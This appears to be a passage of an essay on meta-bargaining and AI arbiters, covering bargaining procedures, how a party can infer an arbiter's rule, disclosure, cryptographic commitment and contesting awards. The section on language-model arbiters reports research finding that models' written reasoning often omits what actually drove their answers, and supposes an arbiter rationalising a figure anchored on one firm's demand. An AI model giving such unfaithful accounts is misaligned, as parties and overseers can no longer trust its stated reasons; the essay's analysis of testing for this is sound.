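In meta-bargaining, each party names a bargaining solution instead of an outcome, and a fixed procedure turns the two solutions into one agreement. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) credits the idea to the economist Eric van Damme. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) argued that both parties in meta-bargaining should name Nash's solution.

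His procedure is easy to follow on the machine dispute if A names Kalai-Smorodinsky and B names Nash.

1. Each firm claims what its own rule would give it. A claims 72 points and B claims 30.
2. If the two claims are feasible together, each firm gets what it claimed. Here they would take 132 hours, and there are only 120.
3. Otherwise, the procedure removes every agreement that gives a firm more than it has just claimed, and the firms apply their rules again to what is left.
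4. The firms repeat this until their claims fit together, or keep getting closer to doing so.

A's claim falls from 72 to about 65.5, then 62.6, then 61.3, and approaches 60. This happens because each cut lowers the most A could get, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on that maximum. B's claim stays at 30 because (60, 30) is still available, and removing other agreements doesn't change Nash's solution. The result is (60, 30), so A gained nothing by naming the rule it preferred. If both firms had named Kalai-Smorodinsky, B would have got 24 and could have raised this to 30 by switching to Nash.

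A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither party can do better by changing its own choice. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* shows, as its main result, that Nash's rule is the only one that both parties can choose in equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

This requires several assumptions. The parties may name only rules that are efficient, symmetric, scale-invariant and risk-sensitive, meaning that a party never loses because its opponent becomes more risk-averse. B therefore can't name the egalitarian rule, and neither firm can name a rule that gives it everything. In the usual version of such games, the parties also know each other's utilities and care only about their own. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) describes a game that lets any number of parties name any bargaining solution and still leads to the Nash solution.

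The procedure itself is more questionable. It works by removing agreements that nobody has chosen, and Nash's rule is known for giving the same result when such agreements are removed. Van Damme does show that a much weaker axiom can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives, but a firm that thinks lost options should matter still has good reason to reject a procedure that keeps removing them.

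The procedure can also waste part of the surplus. If A names Nash and B names Kalai-Smorodinsky, they claim only 60 and 24 points. Both claims can be met at once, and the machine stands idle for 12 hours. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) corrected this inefficiency without changing the conclusion.

#### Other procedures and the regress

Other changes to the procedure do change the conclusion. In 1988, the economist Youngsub Chun modified it so that Kalai-Smorodinsky became the only optimal rule. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2003) improves on his version and reaches the same result. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's procedure again, so that the only equilibrium is the egalitarian rule.

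*The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) instead has the parties move towards an agreement step by step. Each party does best by naming the rule that gives it the most, whatever rule the other names. The result is the discrete Raiffa solution, which takes the midpoint between the two extreme demands as a new no-deal point and then repeats the process. In the machine dispute, the extremes are (120, 0) and (0, 40), so the first midpoint is (60, 20). From there the extremes are (80, 20) and (60, 30), and their midpoint is (70, 25), which uses all the hours.

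| Procedure | Rule that results | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's | Nash | (60, 30) |
| Chun's | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (72, 24) |
| Chun's, modified again | Egalitarian | (40, 40) |
| Averaging | Discrete Raiffa | (70, 25) |

Procedures can give different settlements even when the parties name the same rules. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) improves the disagreement point step by step until it reaches the frontier. Suppose the arbiter does this by guaranteeing each firm the lower of the two amounts that the named rules would give it. If A names Kalai-Smorodinsky and B names Nash, the new disagreement point is (60, 24). Either rule then divides the remaining 12 hours equally, so the settlement is (66, 27) instead of the (60, 30) that van Damme's procedure gives.

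A will therefore want Chun's procedure, and B will want the one that leads to the egalitarian rule. They could bargain over the procedure, but they would need another procedure for that, and its design would again favour one of them. Their disagreement need not shrink as they repeat this.

People who disagree about outcomes can often agree on a procedure if they can't predict its result. Two friends who want to see different films may happily toss a coin because neither knows how it will land. The two firms, however, can work out where each procedure leads before accepting it, so their disagreement about outcomes is likely to carry over to procedures. The regress stops only if the firms happen to agree at some level, or if something other than their bargaining, such as a law, a custom or the arbiter's designer, settles the choice. Meta-bargaining can show that a rule follows from a procedure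 the parties already accept, but not that a party who rejects the procedure is making a mistake.

### AI agents with different ideas of fairness

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when each side sends its own AI agent instead of using an arbiter. If developers separately train their agents to pursue different ideas of a fair outcome, the researchers call the result normative disagreement.

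In their simplest example, two agents each choose option B or option S. They get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 and 2 if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. Choosing B gives the largest total payoff, and choosing S gives the worse-off agent the most. Tossing a shared coin between the two options maximises the Nash product, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Each choice follows a respectable principle, but two agents that follow different principles may both get nothing.

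The experiments used small agents that learned by trial and error in simple repeated games. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents usually cooperated with partners they hadn't trained with. In the bargaining games, agents did slightly worse with such partners when both had the same standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed. In one game, where agents moved around a grid collecting coins, some agents treated a partner's attempt at a more equal outcome as cheating and punished it.

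As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a set of acceptable standards and let them switch when they noticed a partner following a different one. Coordination then failed only if the two agents' sets shared no standard. But an agent that accepted either the largest total payoff or a more equal outcome always ended up with the more equal outcome if its partner accepted only that.

These agents were far simpler than current AI systems and knew each other's rewards exactly, so we can infer little from their failure rates about how today's systems would negotiate. But the problem with flexibility doesn't depend on the technology. An arbiter might ask both firms which rules they could accept. If A named Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky while B named only Nash, A would lose 12 hours because it was willing to accept either rule.

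A developer can avoid such disagreement by training a language model to follow one rule. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) computed Nash's solution for negotiations between language models about trading fruit and scheduling meetings, and suggested that developers might want to train models to imitate it. A model trained this way would follow Nash's rule because its developer chose it, so its use of the rule would be no more evidence that the rule is right than the developer's own opinion. Agreement among several models would add little if their developers had all chosen the same rule.

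### A range of reasonable rules

Perhaps several rules meet every requirement that both parties could reasonably insist on, and nothing further makes one of them correct. If so, an arbiter makes no mistake by using any of them. A party can still object if the arbiter uses a rule outside this set, treats similar disputes differently, or has no reason for its choice that it could give to both sides.

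The range of defensible solutions has limits. Suppose two people can divide a prize in any proportion, but if the first takes all of it, the second gets a tiny scrap that only they can use. Steinerberger shows that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give each person about half the prize. Peitler's relative utilitarianism gives the first person the whole prize because that makes the scrap available, and its supporters would have to explain to the second person why the scrap matters so much.

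Consistency can be easier to judge than fairness. An arbiter might use Kalai-Smorodinsky when its regular customer is in A's position and Nash when the customer is in B's. Each award would follow a reasonable rule, but the pattern would violate symmetry because the result would depend on who the parties are. Abramowitz and Mattei show more generally that when a decision-maker applies different axioms to different cases, the single rule that produces the same outcomes can violate the combined standard.

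One objection is that if nothing makes one reasonable rule better than another, choosing between them is arbitrary too, and A loses 12 hours because of it. The reply is that some choices have to be made even though either option would do. A country needs everyone to drive on the same side of the road, for example, even if it has no deep reason to pick the left. This reply is convincing when people benefit from knowing the rule in advance, as the firms would if they planned their work around it. It is much less convincing if the arbiter chose the rule after the dispute began.

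An arbiter could also compromise between the rules. Steinerberger finds that the equal-area rule, which picks the agreement whose line from the no-deal point cuts the feasible set in half, lies almost exactly between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky in his measure of distance. For the machine, it gives about (66.7, 26.7). But B could point out that the egalitarian rule is reasonable too, and that the average of 40, 60 and 72 hours is only about 57. A compromise is also open to dispute, because the middle depends on which rules one counts. An arbiter that fixed its rule before it knew the parties can answer A much better, even if the rule and the award are the same, because it could not have chosen the rule to favour B.

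## How a party could find out which choices were made

Suppose the arbiter fixed its rule before it knew who the parties were, but tells the two firms only the result, which is 60 hours of machine time each, with payoffs of (60, 30). Firm A suspects that the arbiter used the wrong rule or the wrong no-deal outcome. A can't confirm this from the award, because each of the three main rules produces (60, 30) for some no-deal outcome.

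### Why one award does not reveal the rule

Nash's rule gives (60, 30) if the no-deal outcome is (0, 0). The egalitarian rule gives it from (30, 0), because both firms then gain 30 points. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, let A's no-deal utility be zero and B's be *d*. The most A could get is then 120 − 2*d*, since B must keep at least *d* points, and the most B could get is still 40. The award gives both firms the same fraction of their greatest possible gain when

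$$\frac{60}{120-2d}=\frac{30-d}{40-d}$$

This simplifies to *d*² − 60*d* + 600 = 0, so *d* is about 12.7, since the other root is more than B could get. The arbiter may therefore have assumed that the machine would stand idle, that A had 30 hours of other work, or that B could do about 13 of its jobs elsewhere.

Knowing the rule would not reveal the no-deal outcome either. Nash's rule also gives (60, 30) if the no-deal outcome is (20, 10), or any other feasible outcome where A has twice as many points as B. Unequal weights allow still more no-deal outcomes. For example, an arbiter that assumes A would have 20 points without a deal and gives A's gain a weight of 0.4 also gets (60, 30).

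Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011), in *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, prove that this problem arises for any efficient award. If we assume that the no-deal outcome was the award itself, every rule that gives both parties at least their no-deal utility returns that same award. The same thing happens when a contract sends every dispute to the arbiter, because the no-deal outcome is then the arbiter's own award. The result holds even if we know exactly how much each party values every agreement.

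A could show that some of these explanations depend on false assumptions. If A's accounts show no other work, (30, 0) is the wrong no-deal outcome. But the arbiter may have assumed it anyway, so A still doesn't know which no-deal outcome the arbiter used.

### Rerunning the dispute with one fact changed

The rules respond differently when the facts change, so A can learn much more by changing one fact and running the arbiter again. The table shows four arbiters that all give (60, 30) in the original dispute. All results are in the original units.

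| Rule and no-deal outcome | B has 30 jobs instead of 40 | B's points are doubled | B's jobs take three hours instead of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, (0, 0) | (60, 30) | (60, 30) | (60, 20) |
| Nash, (20, 10) | (60, 30) | (60, 30) | (55, 21.7) |
| Egalitarian, (30, 0) | (60, 30) | (75, 22.5) | (52.5, 22.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, (0, 12.7) | (69.3, 25.4) | (60, 30) | (41, 26.3) |

Removing ten of B's jobs changes only the Kalai-Smorodinsky result, and doubling B's points changes only the egalitarian one. These two tests identify the rule, but they can't tell the two Nash arbiters apart. Making B's jobs take longer does tell them apart, because it changes how many hours A must give up for each of B's points.

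Reruns can also detect unequal weights. If the award had been (72, 24) from a no-deal outcome of (0, 0), the arbiter could have used either the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule or Nash's rule with a weight of 0.6 for A. If we give B 60 jobs instead of 40 and rerun the arbiter, the award changes to (60, 30) under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule but stays at (72, 24) under the weighted Nash rule.

These tests require extensive access, because the tester has to run the same version of the system on the same data and change one input at a time. If the new input describes B's jobs as slower and the arbiter also revises its estimate of what B would do without a deal, the result is hard to interpret because two things have changed. The tester must therefore be able to hold the no-deal outcome fixed. Chance variation between runs must also be small, or at least measurable.

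Most of the changes in the table are to B's data, which A may not be allowed to change, but A can run similar tests with its own data. If A doubles its points, only the egalitarian arbiter's solution changes, to (48, 36) in the original units. If A says it can use the machine for at most 90 hours, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky arbiter's solution changes, to about (58.9, 30.6). A private tool like the AAA-ICDR's Resolution Simulator, but for an arbiter that computes bargains, would be enough for both tests.

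A party could also use the same tool before the hearing to find out which exaggeration would help it most. Allowing reruns only after the award, on a sealed copy of the inputs, would be safer. A neutral expert could run them if B's data are confidential.

### What economists can recover from many awards

If A can't rerun the arbiter, it might compare awards across many disputes. Economists have worked for decades on a similar problem, in which they can see how a firm and a union split a sum of money but not how much each side values it.

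*On refutability of the Nash bargaining solution* (Carvajal and González, 2014), an earlier version of which appeared in *Three essays on Bargaining* (González Gómez, 2012), examines when observed divisions can refute Nash's rule. A single division can never refute it, even if we know both no-deal utilities, because for any division there are utility functions under which Nash's rule gives exactly that division.

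Two divisions can be enough to rule out Nash's rule if both people's no-deal utilities are known. Suppose two people divide £100,000 and later £120,000, with the same no-deal utilities each time, and one of them gets less the second time. Nash's rule could not have produced both divisions, whatever the two people's utilities, provided that both always prefer more money and value each extra pound less than the one before. But if even one person's no-deal utilities are unknown, Nash's rule could have produced any set of divisions, however large.

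The rule becomes testable again if we assume that the unknown no-deal utilities stay the same from one division to the next. But a failed test doesn't show whether the rule or this assumption is false. An arbiter accused of departing from Nash's rule could always answer that the parties' alternatives had changed.

Chiappori and colleagues show that Nash's rule becomes testable if one also assumes that the sum being divided doesn't affect the no-deal utilities, and that for each side there is some variable, such as age or education, that affects only that side. If the rule holds, both sides must then get more when the sum grows, and the split can respond to the two variables only in certain ways. In one of their examples, the test is whether a single coefficient in a statistical model is zero.

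We need more information to recover the utilities and no-deal utilities themselves. We could use a variable that changes what a party gets without a deal but not how much it values a deal, such as a payment due if the talks fail. Or we could learn one side's utilities from another source, which may be realistic if that side is a company that cares only about expected profit. Both methods assume that the parties used Nash's rule.

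Identifying the rule is harder still. Under the conditions that make Nash's rule testable, the egalitarian rule and the rule that picks the largest sum of utilities fit exactly the same data as Nash's rule, but with different utilities. Data could in principle distinguish Kalai-Smorodinsky from these three. Unequal weights are no easier to detect, because ordinary Nash can explain any data that weighted Nash can.

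If the claimant always gets two thirds of the money in a long series of awards, and both sides would get nothing without a deal, at least two rules could explain the awards. Nash's rule gives this split if the claimant's utility is proportional to money and the other side's is the square root of money. The egalitarian rule gives it if both utilities are proportional to money and the arbiter counts each of the other side's pounds twice. More awards of the same kind won't show which rule the arbiter used.

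*On the consistency of data with bargaining theories* (Chambers and Echenique, 2014) proves that, for any number of people dividing money, the Nash, egalitarian and largest-sum rules make essentially the same prediction if everyone gets the same amount without a deal and that amount is the same in every case. The prediction is that everyone gets more whenever there is more to divide. For any data that pass this test, a single set of utilities makes all three rules fit.

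But they also point out that if we can observe the utilities as well as the money and the no-deal outcome, each rule makes predictions that the others don't. Economists can't look up a married couple's utilities, but an AI arbiter that computes a bargain has to store them as numbers. If A could see those numbers, the set of feasible agreements and the no-deal outcome, one award might be enough to identify the rule. When the no-deal outcome is (0, 0), only Nash's rule among the main three gives (60, 30).

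Without them, statistical evidence is mostly useful to parties with many cases, such as insurers. A regulator or a claimants' association could pool awards, but the methods assume that the bargainers are the same in every case or that the researcher can account for their differences. The calculations can also be difficult. In *Nash bargained consumption decisions*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011) analyse pairs who bargain over what to consume when the no-deal outcomes are known. Because the exact test is hard to compute, they also offer simpler conditions.

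### What a disclosure should contain

The most direct route is for the arbiter to disclose its choices. In the machine dispute, this would take about a page:

- the agreements it treated as feasible
- each firm's points and the evidence for them
- the no-deal outcome, and whether it is the status quo, an outside option or a forecast of a court's decision
- the rule and the weights
- the other rules and no-deal outcomes it considered, and what they would have given

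A could then recompute the award by hand. The last item shows which choices affected the result. If every reasonable alternative gives A between 58 and 62 hours, a challenge would hardly be worth the effort.

Parties often can't work out for themselves which choices were made. Participants in Hakimov's experiment, for example, can't tell from what they see which version of the platform they got.

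Recomputing the award shows that the disclosed choices lead to it, but not that the arbiter made those choices. An arbiter that applied the egalitarian rule from (30, 0) could publish a calculation that reaches the same award using Nash's rule from (0, 0). Even if this arguably does A no harm, because the published reasons are good enough to support the award, the arbiter might publish a different rule in the next dispute, and no single disclosure would reveal the pattern.

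#### The other side's lowest acceptable offer

Disclosure can expose information that B would like to keep private, especially the least it would have accepted. Even if the arbiter withholds that figure, A may be able to calculate it. Suppose the firms are dividing £100,000, A would get £20,000 without a deal, and the arbiter awards A £45,000 and B £55,000. If A knows that the arbiter splits the surplus equally, it can work out that the surplus was £50,000, so B would have got £30,000 without a deal. If the firms negotiate again next year, A will know that B might have accepted as little as £30,000 this time.

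Disclosing B's no-deal amount can harm B, but how much varies a lot. In a one-off dispute with a binding award, B has much less reason to keep the amount secret once the award is made. Sometimes B has no secret to protect, because the amount is the arbiter's own forecast of what a court would decide. When the amount is sensitive, the arbiter could show it only to A's lawyer or to an independent expert. Secrecy can also cost A money, because A loses £5,000 for every £10,000 by which the arbiter overestimates B's no-deal amount.

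The arbiter can also give a reason that reveals less. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026) explains why a candidate lost an election by finding the smallest set of head-to-head results that guarantees the loss, whatever the other results are. The same idea works for bargaining. If A asks why it didn't get 72 hours, the arbiter can reply that (60, 30) was feasible and has a product of 1,800, while (72, 24) has a product of 1,728. A needs to know the no-deal outcome and B's points for these two agreements, but not how B values anything else.

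Contet and colleagues also cite research finding that being able to recompute a decision from published data doesn't by itself make people trust it. That is a good reason to add a readable explanation, but the data should stay because a party looking for an error needs the numbers more than reassurance.

### Misreporting when the rule is known

Once the parties know the rule, they can tailor what they say about their preferences. In the tariff negotiation, each side did best by appearing risk-neutral. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed this incentive for two people who divide a single good under Nash's rule and may report only risk-averse or risk-neutral preferences.

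This is less alarming than it sounds, because the rule's penalty for risk aversion disappears if everyone appears risk-neutral. But the rule still penalizes a risk-averse party that is honest about its preferences or badly advised. Publishing the rule, with plain advice about how it treats risk aversion, would reduce that disadvantage.

The result depends on which reports about risk the arbiter accepts. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, also lets people claim to enjoy risk. In his main example, two people divide a bundle of goods, and the first is more risk-averse than the second. Honest reports give the first person a third of the bundle. If the arbiter accepts only reports of risk aversion or risk neutrality, the first person gets half. If it accepts any report, the first person's share can be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

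Nash's rule guarantees each party at least half of its greatest possible utility, as measured by its own report. A person who claims that anything less than three quarters of the bundle is worth less than half of the whole can therefore insist on three quarters. Gómez assumes that a coin toss decides who gets everything if the two reports can't be reconciled. The other person accepts a quarter because the coin toss would be no better. Whoever can commit to a report first has an advantage, so an arbiter may favor one side by letting it file earlier.

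An arbiter can avoid this by accepting only risk-averse or risk-neutral reports. Gómez considers this restriction acceptable when an arbitrator runs the procedure. The arbiter would have to tell the parties about the restriction, since it affects the result as much as the rule does.

Switching to Kalai-Smorodinsky doesn't prevent manipulation, because that rule also rewards a party for seeming less risk-averse. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, studies the harder case in which the parties can also misstate which goods they want. No single report is then best regardless of what the other side does, and the result can be wasteful. But if two people are exchanging goods they already own, both report linear utilities, and neither could do better with another report, the agreement is one they could have reached by trading at market prices, given their true preferences.

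This holds for every efficient rule that gives each party at least its no-deal utility, so the arbiter's choice between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky matters much less at these equilibria. What each party owned at the start still matters, because it is both the no-deal outcome and what each party has to trade with. The result is hard to apply to the jersey dispute, where nobody owns an apology before the bargaining starts. But it suggests that a party facing a well-advised opponent may gain more by checking the no-deal outcome than by attacking the rule.

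Keeping the rule secret would not stop misreporting. Parties can guess that exaggerating the value of their alternatives to agreement will help them under any of the main rules, and an insurer with thousands of cases can learn the details of the rule from experience. Secrecy mainly disadvantages people who use the arbiter once. Checking reports against records is a better defence, though the arbiter would then have more of its own estimates to disclose.

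### Justifying an award by axioms

An arbiter could defend its award without describing its calculation. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) distinguishes explanations, which give the reasons for what a system did, from justifications, which show that the decision meets accepted standards such as fairness or efficiency. Most of the work the paper surveys is about justification, and much of it comes from voting theory.

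*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) describes methods by Cailloux and Endriss (2016) and Boixel and Endriss (2020) that explain the winner of an election as the only candidate left after a program has repeatedly applied a set of axioms. A committee can use such a method even if its members disagree about voting rules, as long as they accept the axioms.

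Nash's proof already gives a justification of this kind for (60, 30). Because the proof relies on separate axioms, A can say exactly where it disagrees. If A thinks lost opportunities should count, it will reject the last step.

However, A can't learn from a justification what the arbiter did. If the award had been (72, 24), the arbiter could have printed the proof for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which is just as valid. A also can't use the axioms to check whether the inputs are right. The ballots in an election are given, but in a simulated bargain the arbiter estimates the utilities and the no-deal outcome, and the proof starts from those estimates. An arbiter that wrongly credited A with 24 points of other work could give a valid proof that Nash's axioms lead to (72, 24).

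An axiom may also be easy to satisfy. In an example from Suryanarayana and colleagues, three housemates share a rent of $3. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. The first pays the whole rent and the others live for free. This division is envy-free, which is a standard fairness axiom, because the first housemate would gain nothing by moving to a free room they value at nothing. Yet the first housemate has an obvious reason to object. To judge the division, they would need to know which other envy-free divisions were possible.

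Boehmer and colleagues describe a different method that works even if the process is opaque. They start with the winners of an election and work out how much influence each voter would need to have had to produce that result. Each voter gets an imaginary budget to spend on winners they approve of. Every winner costs one unit, and the supporters of a losing candidate must not have more than one unit left between them. If only very unequal budgets fit the result, some voters had more influence than others. Many sets of budgets can fit the same result, so the method needs principles for choosing among them. In experiments, it could detect unequal influence where it existed.

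Similarly, for a bargain, we can work out which weights would make the award a weighted Nash result. If the no-deal outcome is (0, 0), an award of (72, 24) implies a weight of 60% for A, whatever rule the arbiter really used. This figure doesn't depend on the units, and B could compare it across disputes, but it does depend on the no-deal outcome. If A could get 20 points from other work without a deal, the same award would imply a weight of only 52%. An arbiter accused of favouring A could therefore defend itself by pointing to A's alternatives, and B would need to see the evidence for them.

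### Committing to a rule in advance

Disclosures and justifications come after the award, when the arbiter already knows whom each choice would help. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed using cryptography to show that a decision-maker fixed its rule beforehand and then applied it. For an arbiter, the procedure could work as follows:

1. Before any dispute arises, the arbiter publishes a commitment, a short code computed from its rule and a secret random number. The code doesn't reveal the rule, but the arbiter can't later produce a different rule that matches it.
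2. When the inputs are final, the arbiter commits to them in the same way. Each party can check that its own data went in unchanged.
3. With the award, the arbiter publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule turns the committed inputs into this award. Anyone can verify the proof without learning the inputs.

The arbiter should normally publish the rule and hide only the private data. A could then verify, without seeing B's points, that the arbiter applied Nash's rule to B's real submissions.

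For Nash's rule, the proof can be fairly simple, because it is much easier to check the best agreement than to find it. With a no-deal outcome of (0, 0) and the feasible set used here, (60, 30) has the largest product if every feasible agreement satisfies

$$\frac{x}{60}+\frac{y}{30}\le 2$$

Multiplying by 60 gives *x* + 2*y* ≤ 120, which is the limit on the machine's hours. A program that proves this inequality and the feasibility of (60, 30) has proved the whole calculation.

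An arbiter that commits only to a rule can still steer the result through the inputs. For example, if it has promised to use Nash's rule, it can give A 72 hours by estimating that A has 24 points of other work, because the rule gives (72, 24) when the no-deal outcome is (24, 0). The commitment should also cover how the arbiter estimates the no-deal outcome, including what counts as no deal and which evidence it will use. The arbiter must also publish only one commitment for each type of dispute. Otherwise, it could commit to several rules and reveal whichever one suits it.

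This method can prove that the arbiter didn't choose the rule to favour B, but not that the estimates are accurate or that the rule is fair, since the arbiter can commit to a biased rule just as easily.

### When the arbiter is a language model

Everything so far assumes that the arbiter applied some rule, but a language model that reads the file and writes an award may not have done so. An instruction to "propose the agreement the firms would have reached" specifies neither a rule nor a no-deal outcome. The model might in effect apply the Nash solution in one dispute and split the hours equally in another, or its award might depend on how confidently each firm writes.

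Cryptography doesn't remove this difficulty. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang showed how to prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a particular output from a particular input. Such a proof would show A that the arbiter didn't swap the model or edit the award. But it would verify only that the model had produced the award from the given input, so A would still not know whether the model had maximised a product, equalised the gains or done neither.

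A could read the model's stated reasons, which will sometimes be enough to expose an error. If the model writes that it applied Nash's rule from (0, 0) and awards (66, 27), A can multiply the numbers and get 1,782, which is less than 1,800. This proves, without access to the model, that the award doesn't follow from the stated rule.

Even if an AI arbiter's arithmetic is right, its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the award. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. One firm's opening demand could influence an AI arbiter in the same way. The model might settle on a figure close to the demand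 and then write a plausible argument for it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of inconsistency. The researchers asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and argued for it each time. By the paper's measure, this happened at a rate of 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and neither experiment involved bargaining, so we can infer little from the percentages about an arbiter in use today. But the experiments do show that a coherent written argument is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

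Reruns provide better evidence because they test what the model does. A tester could swap the firms' names, present B's case first, or state B's points in different units, and run each version many times. If the awards follow Nash's rule throughout, it is reasonable to treat the model as a Nash arbiter, whatever explanation it gives. If ten runs on the same file give A anywhere from 55 to 70 hours, the random variation is larger than the 12-hour difference between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky awards, and the model is not applying a fixed rule.

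A simpler solution is to keep the language model out of the final calculation. The model can read the documents and estimate the points and the no-deal outcome, and an ordinary program can then apply a published rule. Nobody then has to infer the rule from the model's behaviour or explanations. CREA already keeps its chatbot out of the calculation.

The estimates would still come from the model, and the reasons it gives for them might not be the real ones. A can again test the effect of the evidence directly. If the model credits B with 10 points of other work and cites a customer's letter, A can ask for a rerun without the letter. If the estimate stays at 10, it probably didn't depend on the letter, and A can try removing B's other documents one at a time.

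## Grounds for contesting the choices, and how they have fared in court

Suppose A's reruns show that the arbiter applied Nash's rule and credited B with 10 points of other work. That explains the award of (50, 35), but to get it changed, A still has to show that something went wrong and that whoever has power over the award ought to correct it.

### Contestability and recourse

Contestability is a party's ability to obtain and use grounds for reversing a decision. It differs from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. An arbiter would offer recourse by telling A that it will get 10 more hours next year under Nash's rule if it first finds 20 hours of other work. In giving that advice, the arbiter assumes that this year's award was right. A would contest the award by saying that it already had the other work and the arbiter overlooked it.

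Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, and contestability as backward-looking and adversarial. An institution loses little by giving advice, but it may lose trust or money by admitting an error, so it has a motive to hide errors. They distinguish both from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the system at all. Developers have to justify a system to everyone it affects, whereas a person who contests a decision has to find the error in it.

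This division is hard to apply to bargains. An objection to Nash's rule applies to every dispute the arbiter settles, so on Huang and Grote's scheme it looks like a question of justification. But A encounters the rule only through its own award, so to contest that award, A has to turn its general objection into an objection to the rule's effect in this case.

Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. If repeated runs on the same file give A anywhere from 55 to 70 hours, someone should review the award, but the runs don't show what A should have got.

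### Evidence that should overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make a decision maker reverse a decision by its own standards. They consider yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't observe this in advance. It therefore estimates the probability of repayment and lends if

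$$\hat p(\tilde x) > \tau$$

where $\hat p$ is the bank's model, $\tilde x$ is the information it holds about the applicant and τ is the lowest probability it accepts.

A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would in fact have repaid, or because the correct probability of repayment, given accurate information, was above τ. One can be true without the other. For example, an applicant with hopeless finances who later wins the lottery would have repaid, but no one could have predicted that from the evidence available at the time.

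The bank should change its decision if its records contain an incorrect value and correcting it would reverse the outcome. It should also do so when presented with a fact that the model never considered but that would change the answer, which the paper calls overruling evidence. For example, a student whom a school's software accuses of cheating might produce dated drafts and handwritten notes.

The third kind is disagreement among equally good models, or predictive multiplicity. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about one person. If 70% of them would refuse the loan and 30% would grant it, the chance that a model drawn at random is wrong about this applicant is at least 30%. Either granting or refusing is correct, so at least the smaller group must be wrong:

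$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min\{P(\text{grant}),\, P(\text{refuse})\}$$

In all three arguments, the applicant holds the bank to commitments it has already made. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage because most disputes never reach a court, and the applicant has to persuade the bank itself.

The same feature limits how much these arguments can help A. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the decision maker's own norms, such as a student's claim that schools shouldn't penalise the use of AI in exams. Challenges to a bargaining solution are often of this kind. If the arbiter is committed to Nash's rule, proof that Kalai-Smorodinsky would give A more hours does not show that the arbiter erred by its own standards.

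### Why explanations often fall short

Several common tools explain a model's output. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the result. LIME estimates whether each input pushes the result up or down in cases similar to the one being explained. Anchors looks for a few facts that are enough to keep the result the same in similar cases.

People hope to find errors by comparing such explanations with common sense. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely, something seems wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's case. If the bank refuses one applicant and accepts another who is almost identical, the mistake may have been accepting the second.

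With bargains, the clash may result from a property of the rule rather than a mistake. For example, A might find that it would have got more hours if half of B's jobs had been slower. Nash's rule can have this effect even with perfect data.

Huang and Grote raise a different problem: many counterfactuals are true at once. A was awarded 50 hours. It would have got 60 if it had 20 hours of other work, or if B had no other work. The first explanation sounds like advice for next year, while the second would lead A to check B's records. An arbiter that wants to avoid a challenge could give A only the first.

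They suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows which questions are worth asking. The limit protects confidential information. In a bargain, it would also make it harder for A to work out B's lowest acceptable offer through repeated questions.

### Wrong inputs and neglected evidence

A party to a simulated bargain can contest the arbiter's choices on six grounds. Three come from the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe: a wrong input, neglected evidence, and equally good models that lead to different awards. The other three concern the arbiter's standards or how it applied them. The premises of its rule may not fit the case, it may have applied the rule inconsistently or without notice, or its baseline may be unfair.

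A wrong input is the easiest ground to argue. A has to show that the arbiter used a false value and that the true one changes the award. If B has no other work, correcting B's disagreement payoff from 10 points to zero moves the award from (50, 35) to (60, 30). A accepts the rule and the rest of the data, so the arbiter can't resist the correction by defending its method.

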